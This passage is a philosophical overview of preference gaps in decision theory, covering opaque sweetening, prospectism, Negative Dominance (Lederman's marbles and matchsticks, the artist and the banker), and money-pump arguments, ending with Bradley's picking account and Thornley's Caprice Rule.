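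Katie Steele's chapter in Andersson and Herlitz's *Value Incommensurability* describes a case where one person's gain naturally seems to offset another's loss. You are choosing gifts for twins, Pablo and Penelope, whose welfare matters equally to you. One transparent box holds A for Pablo and B for Penelope. The other holds B for Pablo, A for Penelope, and a dollar for each. You have no view about whether A or B would be better for either twin, but surely you should choose the second box. Whatever Pablo loses by getting B, Penelope gains by getting A, and each also gets a dollar. Steele does not claim that the same reasoning must hold for states. Each state corresponds to a better-informed person you might become, and you could reasonably treat that person's attitudes as authoritative, whereas the attitudes you would have if you cared about only one twin have no such authority.

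### Reasons that never count

*Parity, Prospects, and Predominance* has an answer to the claim that paying has the weightier reasons. It argues that under prospectism, the special reasons for rolling have no weight at all. With a twenty-dollar bonus, the argument compares these options:

| | Heads, 1 | Heads, 2–6 | Tails, 1 | Tails, 2–6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right box and a certain $16.67 | B + $16.67 | B + $16.67 | A + $16.67 | A + $16.67 |
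| Left box and a 5/6 chance of $20 | A | A + $20 | B | B + $20 |
| Roll | A | B + $20 | B | A + $20 |

The first two options have the same average bonus (ignoring a fraction of a cent), so prospectism lets you take either. Rolling has the same prospect as the second option, so prospectism also lets you choose either rolling or the first option. But rolling is never worse than the first option and probably better, an advantage the second option lacks. If that advantage mattered, it should decide between options that are otherwise evenly matched. Under prospectism it never does, and it is odd to call something a reason if it can't affect any choice.

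Part of this oddity also arises outside prospectism. An agent without gaps who values money linearly is indifferent to a bet that wins $3.33 if a die shows 2 to 6 and loses $16.67 if it shows 1. The bet will probably win, but the agent has already counted that probability in the bet's expected value. Rolling is also never worse, however, and this reason to roll can conflict with expected utility only for an agent with gaps. For someone without gaps, an option that is never worse and has some chance of being better always has a higher expected utility.

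The argument may also prove more than its author wants. Francis and Gustafsson think that his reasons for allowing you to roll are equally reasons to prefer rolling. If those reasons can decide between otherwise evenly balanced options, Francis and Gustafsson are right, because you must then prefer rolling to the first option in the table. By the same reasoning, you would have to prefer the first of their three gambles to the second, the second to the third, and the third to the first.

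Giving weight only to likely advantages, as Never Worse, Likely Better suggests, still allows a longer circle. One example uses five gambles over five equally likely states, and assumes that adding three dollars to either A or B would not make you prefer it to the other.

| | State 1 | State 2 | State 3 | State 4 | State 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| G1 | A + $3 | B | A | A + $1 | A + $2 |
| G2 | A + $2 | A + $3 | B | A | A + $1 |
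| G3 | A + $1 | A + $2 | A + $3 | B | A |
| G4 | A | A + $1 | A + $2 | A + $3 | B |
| G5 | B | A | A + $1 | A + $2 | A + $3 |

G1 is a dollar better than G2 in three states, and in the other two there is a preference gap between their outcomes. The same is true of G2 and G3, and so on round to G5 and G1. Each gamble is never worse than the next and is 60 per cent likely to be better, although all five have the same prospect. With twenty gambles the figure rises to 90 per cent. This cycle gives a prospectist a good reason to ignore the advantage when prospects are equal. It does not refute the Principle of Predominance, which never requires you to prefer one of these gambles to another. But a defender of the principle then has to deny that the reason given by a probable advantage simply adds to the others, and the argument from the evenly matched options depended on that assumption.

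### A contradiction in four steps

Pay-or-roll is also a problem for some people who are not prospectists. Doody uses principles that do not mention prospects to prove that you must pay, so those principles are inconsistent with Never Worse, Likely Better. His first inconsistency result relied on Neutrality, which many critics of prospectism reject. This one uses dominance, transitivity (for preference, for indifference and for the two combined) and Orthogonal Equipoise, the principle behind the two-button argument.

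Under Orthogonal Equipoise, you are indifferent when the possible advantages on each side, weighted by their probabilities, balance. Suppose you own the left box, still closed, and can also have either a dollar or a ticket with a 1-in-100 chance of winning $100. The dollar has a 0.99 probability of leaving you $1 better off than the ticket would, and the ticket has a 0.01 probability of leaving you $99 better off. Both expected advantages are 99 cents, so you should be indifferent. You may have a preference gap between A and B, but it doesn't affect this choice, because the box holds the same holiday whichever you take.

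The proof places two further options between paying and rolling.

| | Heads, 1 | Heads, 2–6 | Tails, 1 | Tails, 2–6 | Average bonus |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pay | B + $17.50 | B + $17.50 | A + $17.50 | A + $17.50 | $17.50 |
| Left box and $17 | A + $17 | A + $17 | B + $17 | B + $17 | $17.00 |
| Left box and a draw | A | A + $20.25 | B | B + $20.25 | $16.88 |
| Roll | A | B + $20 | B | A + $20 | $16.67 |

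1. You must prefer paying to the left box with $17. The two-button argument, with seventeen dollars added to every outcome, makes you indifferent between the left box with $17 and the right box with $17. Paying gets you the right box with $17.50, which is better in every state.
2. You must prefer the left box with $17 to the left box with the draw. The draw gives you a five-in-six chance of $20.25, worth $16.875 on average. By Orthogonal Equipoise, you are indifferent between the draw and a certain $16.875 when you own the left box either way, and $17 is more than that.
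3. You must prefer the left box with the draw to rolling. First reduce the draw's prize to twenty dollars. The two options now give you the same thing if the die shows 1. If it shows 2 to 6, each gives you a holiday and twenty dollars, but they give you opposite holidays. Doody splits the choice in two, as he did with the buttons. One half concerns only when you get B and its money, and the other only when you get A and its money. In each half, the options differ only in whether the prize comes with heads or with tails, so Orthogonal Equipoise makes you indifferent. Putting the halves together, you are indifferent between the reduced draw and rolling. Restoring the extra 25 cents improves the draw in some states and worsens it in none, so you must prefer it.
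4. By transitivity, you must prefer paying to rolling.

But rolling is never worse than paying and is probably better, so by Never Worse, Likely Better you need not prefer paying. The principles cannot all be true if preference gaps are rational. (The proof needs the same assumptions about the prizes as the button argument.)

### What it costs to escape

Doody thinks the most promising responses are to reject Never Worse, Likely Better or to reject transitivity. He expects prospectists to do the first and, as with the buttons, recommends that defenders of the never-worse principle reject transitivity.

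Someone who rejects transitivity can accept the first three steps and still have no preference between paying and rolling. But as with the buttons, they could then lose money by trading in a circle. They might exchange the right box with $17.50 for the roll, then pay ten cents each time to switch to the draw, then to the $17, then back to the right box, losing thirty cents in total.

A compromise based on Weak Link runs into the same difficulty. On this view, you must take the bonus in Hare's game, because you have no reason not to, but you may roll in pay-or-roll. *Parity, Prospects, and Predominance* gives an example with two dollars in the right box and one in the left, where you must prefer the right box. Suppose the dollar in the left box is replaced with a lottery ticket that has a tiny chance of winning a million, and you like the ticket less than the dollar. The left box is still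 never worse than the right, and it might now be better, so replacing the dollar with something you like less has made the left box permissible. Never Worse, Likely Better would avoid this result, because the ticket will almost certainly lose, but the four-step proof shows that it does not avoid intransitivity.

Deferentialism also avoids the problem, since it already rejects Orthogonal Equipoise. Suppose that the completions differ over the holidays by up to $100 in either direction. If you use the completion that most favours the result of rolling in each state where the die shows 1, rolling is ahead by $15.83. If you use the opposite completions, it is behind by $17.50. You may therefore pay or roll, and your preferences remain transitive. The drawback, described in the last section, is that you may also turn down good odds on a single prize for worse ones.

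Prospectists keep transitivity, dominance and Orthogonal Equipoise, and give up only Never Worse, Likely Better. Doody thinks that they need to explain why that principle seems so plausible, and he doubts that the objections to the never-worse principle apply to it. The forfeited bonus at least partly explains its plausibility. We notice that rolling will probably bring in an extra $2.50, and we overlook the $17.50 it may lose because the loss comes together with a change of holiday. Giving up the principle seems less bad than preferring worse odds or being willing to pay for a round trip. But prospectists still have to say that someone who rolls chose irrationally, even if that person would not prefer the result of paying however the coin and the die had landed.

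## Do the puzzles show that rational preferences have no gaps?

The conflicts so far all depend on which outcome occurs in which state. Lederman (2023), in *Of marbles and matchsticks*, found one that remains even if you ignore states and look only at what each gamble might yield. It involves what he calls Negative Dominance, the principle that if you prefer one gamble to another, you prefer some possible outcome of the first to some possible outcome of the second.

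You can accept Negative Dominance and still insist on taking the dollar in Hare's game, because the right box might give you A+, the left box might give you A, and you prefer A+ to A. It doesn't matter that you would get these outcomes in different states. Lederman thinks that you must take the dollar and that there are good reasons to accept Negative Dominance, though he does not commit to the principle.

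The never-worse principle, by contrast, commits you to at least a permissive form of Negative Dominance. If you don't prefer any outcome of gamble A to any outcome of gamble B, then there is no state in which you prefer A's outcome to B's, so you need not prefer A to B. For agents without gaps, Negative Dominance amounts to the claim, which nobody disputes, that one gamble is at least as good as another if its worst outcome is at least as good as the other's best.

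### A job offer that breaks the principle

Francis and Gustafsson describe a choice between a plain job offer and a mystery package that is equally likely to be either of two other deals. The case is a counterexample if you share their judgment that the plain offer is preferable. Suppose every day of holiday is worth the same sum to you, but that sum ranges from 1,000 to 4,000 dollars across your completions.

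| Value of a day's holiday | Plain offer (160,000 dollars and 35 days) | 100,000 dollars and 55 days | 200,000 dollars and 5 days | Mystery package on average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $1,000 | 195,000 | 155,000 | 205,000 | 180,000 |
| $2,000 | 230,000 | 210,000 | 210,000 | 210,000 |
| $4,000 | 300,000 | 320,000 | 220,000 | 270,000 |

The high salary beats the plain offer if a day is worth 1,000 dollars, and the long holiday beats it if a day is worth 4,000. At other values the plain offer beats both, so you have a preference gap between it and each of them. But whatever a day is worth, the plain offer is worth more than the mystery package is on average. So prospectism violates Negative Dominance, because it requires you to prefer the plain offer to the mystery package even though you don't prefer it to either of the things the package might contain.

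### Mira's marbles and matchsticks

Lederman's own case is about Mira, who owns five marbles and five matchsticks and would always like more of either. She values each linearly, and she neither seeks nor avoids risk. She has a preference gap between keeping what she has and each of two trades. One trade gives up two marbles for four matchsticks, and the other gives up two matchsticks for four marbles. In what Lederman calls the Hard Game, a fair coin decides which trade she makes.

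One possible reason for Mira to prefer the game to what she has is that on average it gains her one marble and one matchstick, which she would gladly accept as a gift. But she prefers neither of the game's prizes to what she has, so if she doesn't care for coin tosses as such, it is hard to see why she would prefer the game. Lederman adds that if Mira could keep what she has or make either trade, she would be stuck. It would be bizarre if replacing the two trades with a coin toss between them made her choice clear.

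If this were the whole conflict, Lederman would side with Negative Dominance, because averages leave out how the marbles and matchsticks are combined. The Easy Game, which wins four of each on heads and loses two of each on tails, has the same averages as the Hard Game and is far easier to accept. What persuaded him that there is a real puzzle is a proof that uses averages only where they leave out nothing of the kind. It has two main premises:

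- Unidimensional Expectations: if you value each item linearly and are neutral about risk, you must be indifferent between a gamble whose prizes differ in only one item and a certain gain of its average.
- Independence: if you are neutral about risk, mixing two gambles with a third in the same proportions must not change whether you find one at least as good as the other.

Lederman regards Unidimensional Expectations as close to a definition of valuing things linearly and being neutral about risk. The proof uses three gambles, each with equally likely prizes. The prizes are written as the change in matchsticks, then the change in marbles.

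| Gamble | Possible changes (matchsticks, marbles) |
|---|---|
| Die Roll | (4, 0), (−4, 0), (0, 4), (0, −4) |
| Improved Die Roll | (4, 0), (−4, 4), (0, 4), (4, −4) |
| Hard Game | (−2, 4), (4, −2) |

1. Winning or losing four matchsticks on a fair coin averages zero, so by Unidimensional Expectations Mira is indifferent between this gamble and keeping what she has. The same goes for winning or losing four marbles.
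2. Let another coin decide which of those two gambles she plays. By Independence, she is indifferent between this arrangement and keeping what she has. It gives the same chances of the same prizes as the Die Roll, so she is indifferent between the Die Roll and keeping what she has.
3. The Improved Die Roll adds four marbles when she loses four matchsticks, and four matchsticks when she loses four marbles. This improves two prizes and worsens none, so she prefers it to the Die Roll, and therefore to what she has.
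4. Two prizes of the Improved Die Roll, (−4, 4) and (0, 4), differ only in matchsticks. By Unidimensional Expectations, she is indifferent between an even chance of them and (−2, 4). In the same way, she is indifferent between an even chance of (4, 0) and (4, −4) and a certain (4, −2).
5. By Independence, she can replace each pair with its certain equivalent, so she is indifferent between the Improved Die Roll and the Hard Game.
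6. By transitivity, she prefers the Hard Game to what she has. But she prefers neither of its prizes to what she has, which contradicts Negative Dominance.

### What the proof needs

Lederman's companion paper, *Incompleteness, Independence, and Negative Dominance*, shows that two assumptions weaker than perfect linearity or risk neutrality are enough for the result. The first is that, for any gamble over amounts of one item, some certain amount strictly between the best and worst prizes is exactly as good as the gamble. The second is that, for any certain amount between two others, a gamble between those two at some odds is exactly as good as the certain amount.

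The conflict does need a range of options on which the gaps have a certain shape. Mira has a gap between what she has and each trade, but she prefers the point halfway between the trades, one more marble and one more matchstick, to what she has. If she were torn only about giving up marbles for matchsticks, and not the reverse, this particular conflict would not arise. But anyone who can be torn about a trade in one direction can presumably be torn about some trade in the other.

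Independence and Negative Dominance are also compatible if an agent's gaps extend to gambles on a single item. Lederman's example is an agent whose completions include every utility function on which more is never worse. But such an agent would have a gap between one matchstick for certain and a 99 per cent chance of a million. Few people would want to defend gaps if they had to accept that one too.

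People who refuse the dollar already reject Independence, but Lederman shows that their principle conflicts with Unidimensional Expectations even without Independence. Two gambles on the same coin illustrate the conflict.

| | Heads | Tails | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matchstick gamble | lose 4 matchsticks | win 4 matchsticks | nothing |
| Marble gamble | lose 2 marbles | win 4 marbles | one marble |

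Unidimensional Expectations requires Mira to prefer the marble gamble. But compared with the matchstick gamble, the marble gamble leaves her with two fewer marbles and four more matchsticks on heads, and four more marbles and four fewer matchsticks on tails. She doesn't prefer its outcome in either state, so the never-worse principle permits her to choose the matchstick gamble. Deferentialism does worse, because it even lets her refuse a fair coin toss on which she would win a hundred matchsticks or lose one.

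### Keeping Negative Dominance without Independence

Lederman also builds a theory for someone who wants to take the dollar and keep Negative Dominance. It replaces Independence with a principle called Good Expectations. You must be indifferent between a gamble and its average whenever you can rank all the gamble's prizes against one another. The theory adds stochastic dominance, in a corrected form like Russell's, and Lederman proves that the combination is consistent with Negative Dominance. (His proof covers a simplified Mira, who has a gap whenever a trade gains her one item and costs her the other.)

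On this theory, Mira should play the Easy Game, because she can rank its two prizes, and may refuse the Hard Game, because she can't rank that game's prizes. In Hare's puzzle, stochastic dominance requires you to take the dollar. These verdicts are attractive, but the theory violates Independence in strange ways. Mira is indifferent between keeping what she has and taking the gamble on four matchsticks, and likewise for the gamble on four marbles. But she is not indifferent between keeping what she has and letting a coin choose between the two gambles. She is also not indifferent between the Improved Die Roll and the Hard Game. Only one of these failures of Independence is needed to block the proof, and Lederman leaves open whether a better theory could avoid the other.

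He has no explanation of why Independence should fail here. Allais's cases do not provide one, because philosophers who use them to defend caution about risk usually hold that caution is permitted, not required. Mira isn't cautious, so the failure has to come only from the gaps in her preferences.

### Where would a preference for the Hard Game come from?

Rejecting Negative Dominance also needs an explanation, and Lederman is not satisfied with the ones he has found. If Mira must prefer the Hard Game, she must care about something in the gamble as a whole beyond how much she likes its prizes. He thinks Schoenfield's complaint about a fetish applies to this preference, though he considers it mistaken as a criticism of taking the dollar. He can make sense of the preference if one of Mira's options is always better for her and it is merely indeterminate which. The Hard Game could then be determinately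 better than what she has even though neither prize is determinately better. But many people who believe in gaps also believe that the facts about value have gaps, so they cannot use this explanation.

Francis and Gustafsson think it is Negative Dominance that involves a fetish. They make the same charge against it as against the never-worse principle, that it depends on overall rankings and not on the considerations behind them. Mira likes marbles for one set of reasons and matchsticks for another, and the Hard Game gives her more of both on average. They think these considerations fully explain a preference for the game.

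A second example comes from population ethics. It assumes that a higher quality of life makes an outcome better, but that a large difference in population size can make two outcomes incomparable. Suppose outcome A has three billion people, B has nine billion and C has six billion, and life is better in A and B than in C. Neither A nor B is better than C, because the populations differ so much. But an even chance of A or B has the same expected population as C and guarantees a higher quality of life, so it is better than C. Francis and Gustafsson, who give the example, see no mystery about where the extra value comes from.

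The case for Negative Dominance also looks weaker when Mira can keep what she has or make either trade. If a marble is worth *r* matchsticks, the two trades are worth 4 − 2*r* and 4*r* − 2. The first is above zero whenever *r* is less than 2, and the second whenever *r* is more than 0.5. So on every completion at least one trade beats keeping what she has, and Hare's rule forbids her to keep it when both trades are available. If that is right, it isn't bizarre that she must also accept a coin toss between them. Lederman makes this point about a similar rule of Levi's but rejects the rule's verdict, because Mira may keep what she has when only one of the trades is offered.

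The principle is harder to defend when the game is repeated. Suppose Mira had plenty of marbles and matchsticks and could play the Hard Game a hundred times. She would end up with more of both as long as heads came up between 34 and 66 times, which has a probability of about 99.9 per cent. Negative Dominance lets her prefer the whole series to what she has, because she prefers many of its outcomes. But if she may refuse any single game because she prefers neither prize to what she has, she may refuse all hundred and miss an almost certain gain. A defender can answer that she should decide about the series as a whole. But then her choice depends heavily on whether she expects to play again, which is odd for someone who values both items linearly.

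### The artist and the banker

Tarsney, Lederman and Spears (2024), in *Share the Sugar*, use Negative Dominance to argue against gaps in value. (They later renamed the paper *A Dominance Argument Against Incompleteness*.) The argument concerns which lives and outcomes are better, not which ones people prefer. An outcome specifies who exists and what life each person leads, and a lottery assigns probabilities to outcomes. The premises are:

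- Negative Dominance: if no outcome of one lottery is at least as good as any outcome of another, then the first lottery is not better than the second. (This is slightly weaker than Lederman's principle for preferences.)
- Personal Good: suppose each person is as likely to exist under one lottery as under another. If the first gives everyone at least as high a chance of a life at least as good as any given life, it is at least as good overall. If it also gives someone a higher chance of a life at least as good as some given life, it is better.
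- Incomparability Transmission: if two lives are incomparable, then two outcomes that differ only in which of those lives one person leads are also incomparable.
- Small Improvements: if one outcome is incomparable with two others, we can make it slightly better or slightly worse for one person, leaving everyone else's life equally good, so that it is still incomparable with both.
- Richness: the outcomes and lotteries that the argument describes are among those we can compare.

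Suppose an artist's life and a banker's life are incomparable, and a fair coin decides which life Patricia and Paul will each lead.

| | Heads | Tails |
|---|---|---|
| Lottery 1 | Patricia an artist, Paul a banker | Patricia a banker, Paul an artist |
| Lottery 2 | both artists, Patricia's life slightly improved | both bankers |

Personal Good implies that lottery 2 is better. Both lotteries give Paul and Patricia an even chance of each life, but Patricia's life as an artist is slightly better in lottery 2.

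Negative Dominance implies that lottery 2 is not better than lottery 1, because no outcome of lottery 2 is at least as good as any outcome of lottery 1. Without the improvement, each outcome of lottery 2 differs from each outcome of lottery 1 in just one person's career, so Incomparability Transmission implies that the two outcomes are incomparable. Small Improvements implies that the outcome with two artists can be slightly improved and remain incomparable with both outcomes of lottery 1. (If it can only be slightly worsened, a similar argument works.)

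If Personal Good and the other premises are true, any two lives are comparable. Tarsney and colleagues also use the argument to challenge the view that adding a person to the world can make two outcomes incomparable, by treating non-existence as one of the lives. They then extend it to whole groups of people, which covers gaps that come from trading total welfare against equality.

Judging one outcome better than another because it is better for someone and worse for nobody leads to cycles. If you replace the three states in Francis and Gustafsson's cycle with three people, each outcome is better than the next for one person and worse for nobody, and the last is related to the first in the same way. This is a reason to doubt the argument that two artists, one with an improved life, are better than an artist and a banker because the change is better for Patricia and not worse for Paul.

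### Which premise should go?

Some egalitarians already reject Personal Good. They would rather toss a coin that gives two people either one unit of welfare each or nothing each than a coin that, depending on how it lands, gives one of them slightly more than a unit and the other nothing, even though the second coin gives each person better prospects. According to Tarsney and colleagues, Bader would also reject Personal Good. But the usual reasons for rejecting it have nothing to do with gaps, and Tarsney and colleagues think the example can plausibly be adapted so that the lottery favoured by Personal Good is no less equal.

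They think defenders of incomparability would do better to reject Negative Dominance. Someone who cares about each person separately can treat an outcome's overall value as a summary that may leave out something that matters when comparing lotteries. Defenders could then adopt a weaker principle, Supervaluational Negative Dominance, which says that one lottery is better than another only if, on every admissible completion, some outcome of the first is better than some outcome of the second. The outcomes can differ from one completion to the next. In the example, two artists with the improvement are better than one of each if an artist's life is at least as good as a banker's, and two bankers are better than one of each if a banker's life is better.

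The job offer and the Hard Game satisfy this principle too. At every value of a day's holiday, the plain offer beats at least one of the packages, and on every completion at least one trade beats what Mira has. Much of the appeal of Negative Dominance comes from the fact that, on each completion, a better gamble contains some prize that is better than something in the other gamble. It is a mistake to infer that the same prize must be better on every completion. Tarsney and colleagues conjecture that the weaker principle is consistent with their other premises when there are finitely many outcomes.

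Infinite cases give another reason to doubt that both main premises always hold. Tarsney and colleagues describe a lottery in which each possible person, if they exist, has a two-in-three chance of a good life, although the total welfare is certain to be negative. The total is negative because people are added in ever larger groups, and in every outcome one group has bad lives and has one more member than all the earlier groups combined. In the mirror image of this lottery, each person has a one-in-three chance of a good life, and the total is certain to be positive. If total welfare determines which outcomes are better, Personal Good implies that the first lottery is better and Negative Dominance implies that it is not, even though there are no gaps in value.

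The parties to the dispute about the dollar therefore have to give up different things.

| | What they give up | What they keep |
|---|---|---|
| Prospectists, including anyone who follows Hare's preferred rule | Negative Dominance | Independence |
| Francis and Gustafsson | Negative Dominance, if gaps are rational | the Sure-Thing Principle, which plays a similar role to Independence |
| Schoenfield, and Bales and colleagues | Independence and, if Lederman is right, Unidimensional Expectations | at least a permissive form of Negative Dominance |
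| Lederman | either Negative Dominance or Independence, if there are gaps; he is undecided | Unidimensional Expectations and taking the dollar |
| Tarsney and colleagues | incomparable value or, failing that, Negative Dominance | Personal Good |

### Is any of this evidence against gaps?

The puzzles are some evidence that rational preferences have no gaps, because an agent without gaps can accept all of these principles. But Lederman doubts that the evidence is strong. Suppose Mira knows that a trade is neither better nor worse for her than what she has, nor exactly as good, and that nothing else is at stake. If she has no preference, it is hard to think of a reason that would persuade her to form one. She could fairly answer that she doesn't have to settle the matter if the facts about value don't settle it. So the puzzles should make us much more confident that rational preferences have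 no gaps only if they make us even more confident that value has none.

We may also learn little about value from the puzzles. Lederman distinguishes the value of outcomes from the value of gambles over them. The difficulty of saying which of two casino bets is worth more gives us no reason to doubt that we can say which of two bundles of dollar bills is worth more. If lives can be incomparable, we should perhaps expect the ranking of gambles over lives to be untidy. Tarsney and colleagues also acknowledge that it seems backwards to use principles about lotteries to settle how an artist's life compares with a banker's. They add that in some infinite cases, weak assumptions imply that any ranking without gaps would be impossible to describe in finite terms.

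Completeness also differs from other requirements of consistency. Someone who holds contradictory beliefs can become consistent by giving one up, but someone with a gap in their preferences can satisfy completeness only by acquiring a new attitude.

Opaque sweetening by itself is weaker evidence against gaps than Mira's puzzle. You can use Hare's boxes against gaps only if you are more confident of both Neutrality and the never-worse principle than you are that someone torn between two careers can be rational. The never-worse principle is trivial for agents without gaps, so their case doesn't support it, and it conflicts with ordinary judgments about apples and poison and about bets on marbles alone. If the principle is false, you must take the dollar, and nothing follows about whether you may have the gap.

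## Can an agent with preference gaps be led step by step to a dominated result?

It can, if the agent treats each choice in isolation. Suppose you prefer A+ to A but have no preference between B and either of them. You hold A+, someone offers you B in exchange, and you may swap. Later the same person offers you A for B, and you may swap again. You now hold A, which is a dominated result because you could have kept A+ by doing nothing.

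Bales and colleagues describe a version that a trader can repeat indefinitely. An agent swaps A for B, pays ten cents to trade B for B+, and then swaps B+ for A. It is back where it started but ten cents poorer, which makes it a money pump. Bales and colleagues set this problem aside because many theories of choice have trouble with series of decisions, and they think agents with preference gaps may be able to use the same remedies, such as committing to plans or taking past decisions into account.

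### Trading closed boxes

An agent who may refuse the bonus can lose it in the same way without seeing inside the boxes. As before, the right box holds B if the coin landed heads and A if it landed tails. You start with the right box and its dollar, and someone offers you two trades.

| Trade | Heads | Tails | Never-worse principle | Prospectism |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right box with the dollar for the left box | B+ for A | A+ for B | allowed | forbidden |
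| Left box for the right box without the dollar | A for B | B for A | allowed | allowed |

After both trades you have B instead of B+, or A instead of A+, so you are worse off however the coin landed. Prospectism prevents this by ruling out the first trade.

Prospectism can still lead you from A+ to A when the lids are open, which weakens this apparent point in its favour. On *u2*, B is worth 10 and A+ only 1, so you may swap A+ for B. On *u1*, A is worth 10 and B nothing, so you may then swap B for A. No single completion allows both swaps, because B would have to be at least as good as A+, and A at least as good as B, which would make A at least as good as A+. Prospectism allows both because it lets you use a different completion for each choice, much as deferentialism lets you use a different one for each state.

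Prospectism can also permit swaps that lead to a dominated result when the lids are closed. Suppose you hold the right box plus a dollar, and a die puts A in that box only on a six. On *u1*, the left box has an expected utility of 8.33 and the right box with the dollar only 2.67, so you may swap. On *u2*, the right box without the dollar has an expected utility of 8.33 and the left box only 1.67, so you may swap back. You then have the box you started with but not the dollar, whatever the die shows.

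### Peterson's weak money pump

Peterson (2015), in *Prospectism and the weak money pump argument*, uses the open-lid sequence to object to Hare's rule. His version adds a third trade, in which you pay a small sum to turn A back into A+. Prospectism permits every trade, even though you know from the start that the series will cost you money. Peterson argues that we should reject any theory that permits such a series.

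The pump is weak because your preferences don't require you to make any of the trades. Someone who prefers A to B, B to C and C to A has a reason to pay at every step, but you could have kept A+. Peterson notes that Gustafsson and Espinoza call such pumps "non-forcing".

A theory isn't obviously at fault for permitting each of two steps that together do harm. A doctor may tell you that you can take either of two painkillers but not both. Hare's rule can likewise forbid the harmful combination if you know which trades are coming and apply the rule to whole plans. The available plans would leave you with A+, B or A, and the rule forbids the one that leads to A because A is not the best of the three on any completion. But Peterson is right that the rule doesn't protect you if you apply it to one choice at a time. Once you have swapped A+ for B, A+ is no longer available, and the rule lets you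 swap B for A.

One way to add the warning is to favour what you already have. Peterson reports a proposal by Nicolas Espinoza that you should never swap unless the other thing is equally good or better. You would then keep A+ and avoid the dominated result. But suppose you start with A and know that you can exchange it for B, and then B for A+. Under the proposal, you would refuse the first exchange and be left with A, which is also a dominated result because you could have had A+.

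### Letting the completions vote

Ensemble prospectism, the refinement of Hare's rule that uses all the completions at once, is a direct reply to Peterson. It treats each completion's ranking as a ballot. If all you know is that A+ is better than A, there are three possible rankings of A+, A and B without ties. You can count these ballots by Borda's rule, which gives two points for first place, one for second and none for last.

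| Ranking | A+ | B | A |
|---|---|---|---|
| A+, then B, then A | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| B, then A+, then A | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| A+, then A, then B | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| Total | 5 | 3 | 1 |

A+ wins the vote, so you aren't allowed to swap it for B, and the money pump never starts. Other voting rules also prevent the pump, provided that you don't change rules between trades or settle ties at random, since either could make the cycle possible again.

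The refinement is also claimed to have a better than even chance of choosing the option with the higher utility. This claim rests on an analogy with a guessing game. Two slips of paper have different numbers on them, and you see one and must guess whether it is the larger. You can do better than chance by drawing a random number and guessing that your slip is the larger only if it beats that number. If the random number falls between the two slips, you are certain to be right, and otherwise you are right half the time. In the vote, A is supposed to serve as the random number. Whenever A falls between A+ and B, A+ must be better, and the other two possible rankings cancel out.

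The slips, however, already have numbers on them, whereas if you really have a gap between two careers, there may be no hidden utility for the vote to discover. The vote also treats the three rankings as equally important, which nothing in your preferences supports. B ranks between A and A+ only if it is worth more than A by less than a dollar. If the difference between A and B could be anything up to ten dollars either way, with every value equally likely, A+ would beat B 55 per cent of the time, not two times in three.

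The totals also depend on which options you list. In the table, B beats A. If you add A−, a slightly worse version of A, there are four rankings, and with three points for first place, A and B tie at six points each. If you list B+ instead of A+, A beats B. So you would come to favour B over A because someone had mentioned a better version of A, which is hard to justify.

More seriously, the vote removes the gap. It gives you a complete ranking in which A+ is above B, so an extra dollar a year decides between law and philosophy. You would still have to choose a career for the sake of a dollar even if, as a defender could say, your preferences still have gaps and only your choices are complete.

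### The holiday puzzle

Bradley's *Pick the sugar* discusses a puzzle, introduced by Brian Hedden, in which you add the bonus yourself. One box holds tickets for a safari and another holds tickets for a scuba-diving holiday, and you know which is which. You have a preference gap between the holidays that fifty dollars would not close. On Monday you must put fifty dollars in one of the boxes, and on Tuesday you choose a box to keep.

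| Monday | Tuesday's options |
|---|---|
| Put the money with the safari | safari and $50, or scuba alone |
| Put the money with the scuba holiday | scuba and $50, or safari alone |

Suppose you put the money with the safari. On Tuesday you have no preference between the safari with fifty dollars and the scuba holiday without it, so it seems that you may choose scuba. But you would then be fifty dollars worse off than if you had put the money in the other box on Monday. Bradley says that three attractive claims conflict here:

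1. Rational preferences can have gaps.
2. You may choose any option if you prefer no other available option to it.
3. You may not take the box without the money on Tuesday.

Each claim has opponents. Martin Peterson, in earlier work, and Adam Elga deny that preferences can have gaps. Hedden seems to favour letting you take the box without the money, and Bradley reads Doody as agreeing. On that view you make no mistake on Tuesday, because nothing you can do then will get you scuba with the money. Bradley rejects the second claim because he finds it intuitively irrational to give up free money.

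The conflict arises because the completions change their advice. On Monday every completion opposes the plan of putting the money with the safari and then taking scuba, since scuba with the money is better. But some completions rank scuba with the money first, scuba alone second and both versions of the safari below. Once the money is with the safari, their favourite is gone, and they recommend scuba alone. Hare's rule does not help, because it needs only one completion in favour. (Bradley does not apply it to the puzzle, since in Hare's game you don't know where the items are and the host places the dollar by chance.)

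An obvious remedy is to make a plan on Monday and keep to it. Bradley considers three objections to this:

- Elga thinks it odd that the same two boxes should call for different choices depending on how you came to face them. This is a version of Separability, the principle that your past decisions are irrelevant to what you should choose now.
- If your preferences determine what you should choose, a plan can matter only by changing them.
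- You might put the money in a box without knowing that you will have to choose between the boxes later, in which case you have no plan to keep to. Bradley gives this objection less weight, since he doubts that people must be consistent about choices they can't foresee.

Other philosophers, including Sarah Moss and Robert Williams, suggest that choosing can settle your preferences. If you put the money with the safari, you would drop the completions that favour scuba, and on Tuesday you would prefer the safari. Bradley thinks this lets a small choice change your attitudes too much. Like Hare's rule, it also rules out compromises that rank first on no completion, which he wants to allow.

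Bradley's own solution uses Edna Ullmann-Margalit and Sidney Morgenbesser's distinction between choosing and picking. You choose when you have a reason to prefer one thing, and you pick when you must take something but have no such reason, as with two identical cans of soup. For Bradley, your preferences determine what you should choose, but when they have a gap, you have to pick. He thinks you can pick rationally or irrationally, and that the rational way is to honour the commitments you made through your earlier choices. These need not be conscious plans. When you assert something, you commit yourself to its logical consequences without working them all out. Likewise, when you put the money with the safari, you commit yourself to taking that box.

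Honouring such commitments leaves you with the money, and it never makes you act against a preference. Bradley leaves open whether taking the box with the money is obligatory or merely recommended. He also keeps Separability for choosing but not for picking, which does not fully answer Elga. A stranger with your preferences who came across the same two boxes on Tuesday could take scuba without fault, while you could not. Bradley has to say that your history can matter when your preferences do not settle what to do. This seems acceptable, because something else then has to determine which option you take.

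### The Caprice Rule

In *There are no coherence theorems*, Elliott Thornley suggests a simpler policy with much the same effect. An agent with gaps can avoid losses by never settling on something worse than an option it has already turned down. The Caprice Rule extends this to whole series of trades. The agent may not make a series of trades if another available series would give a result that is at least as good on every completion and better on some, but it may choose arbitrarily among the rest. So it should also not settle for something now if it could have something better later.

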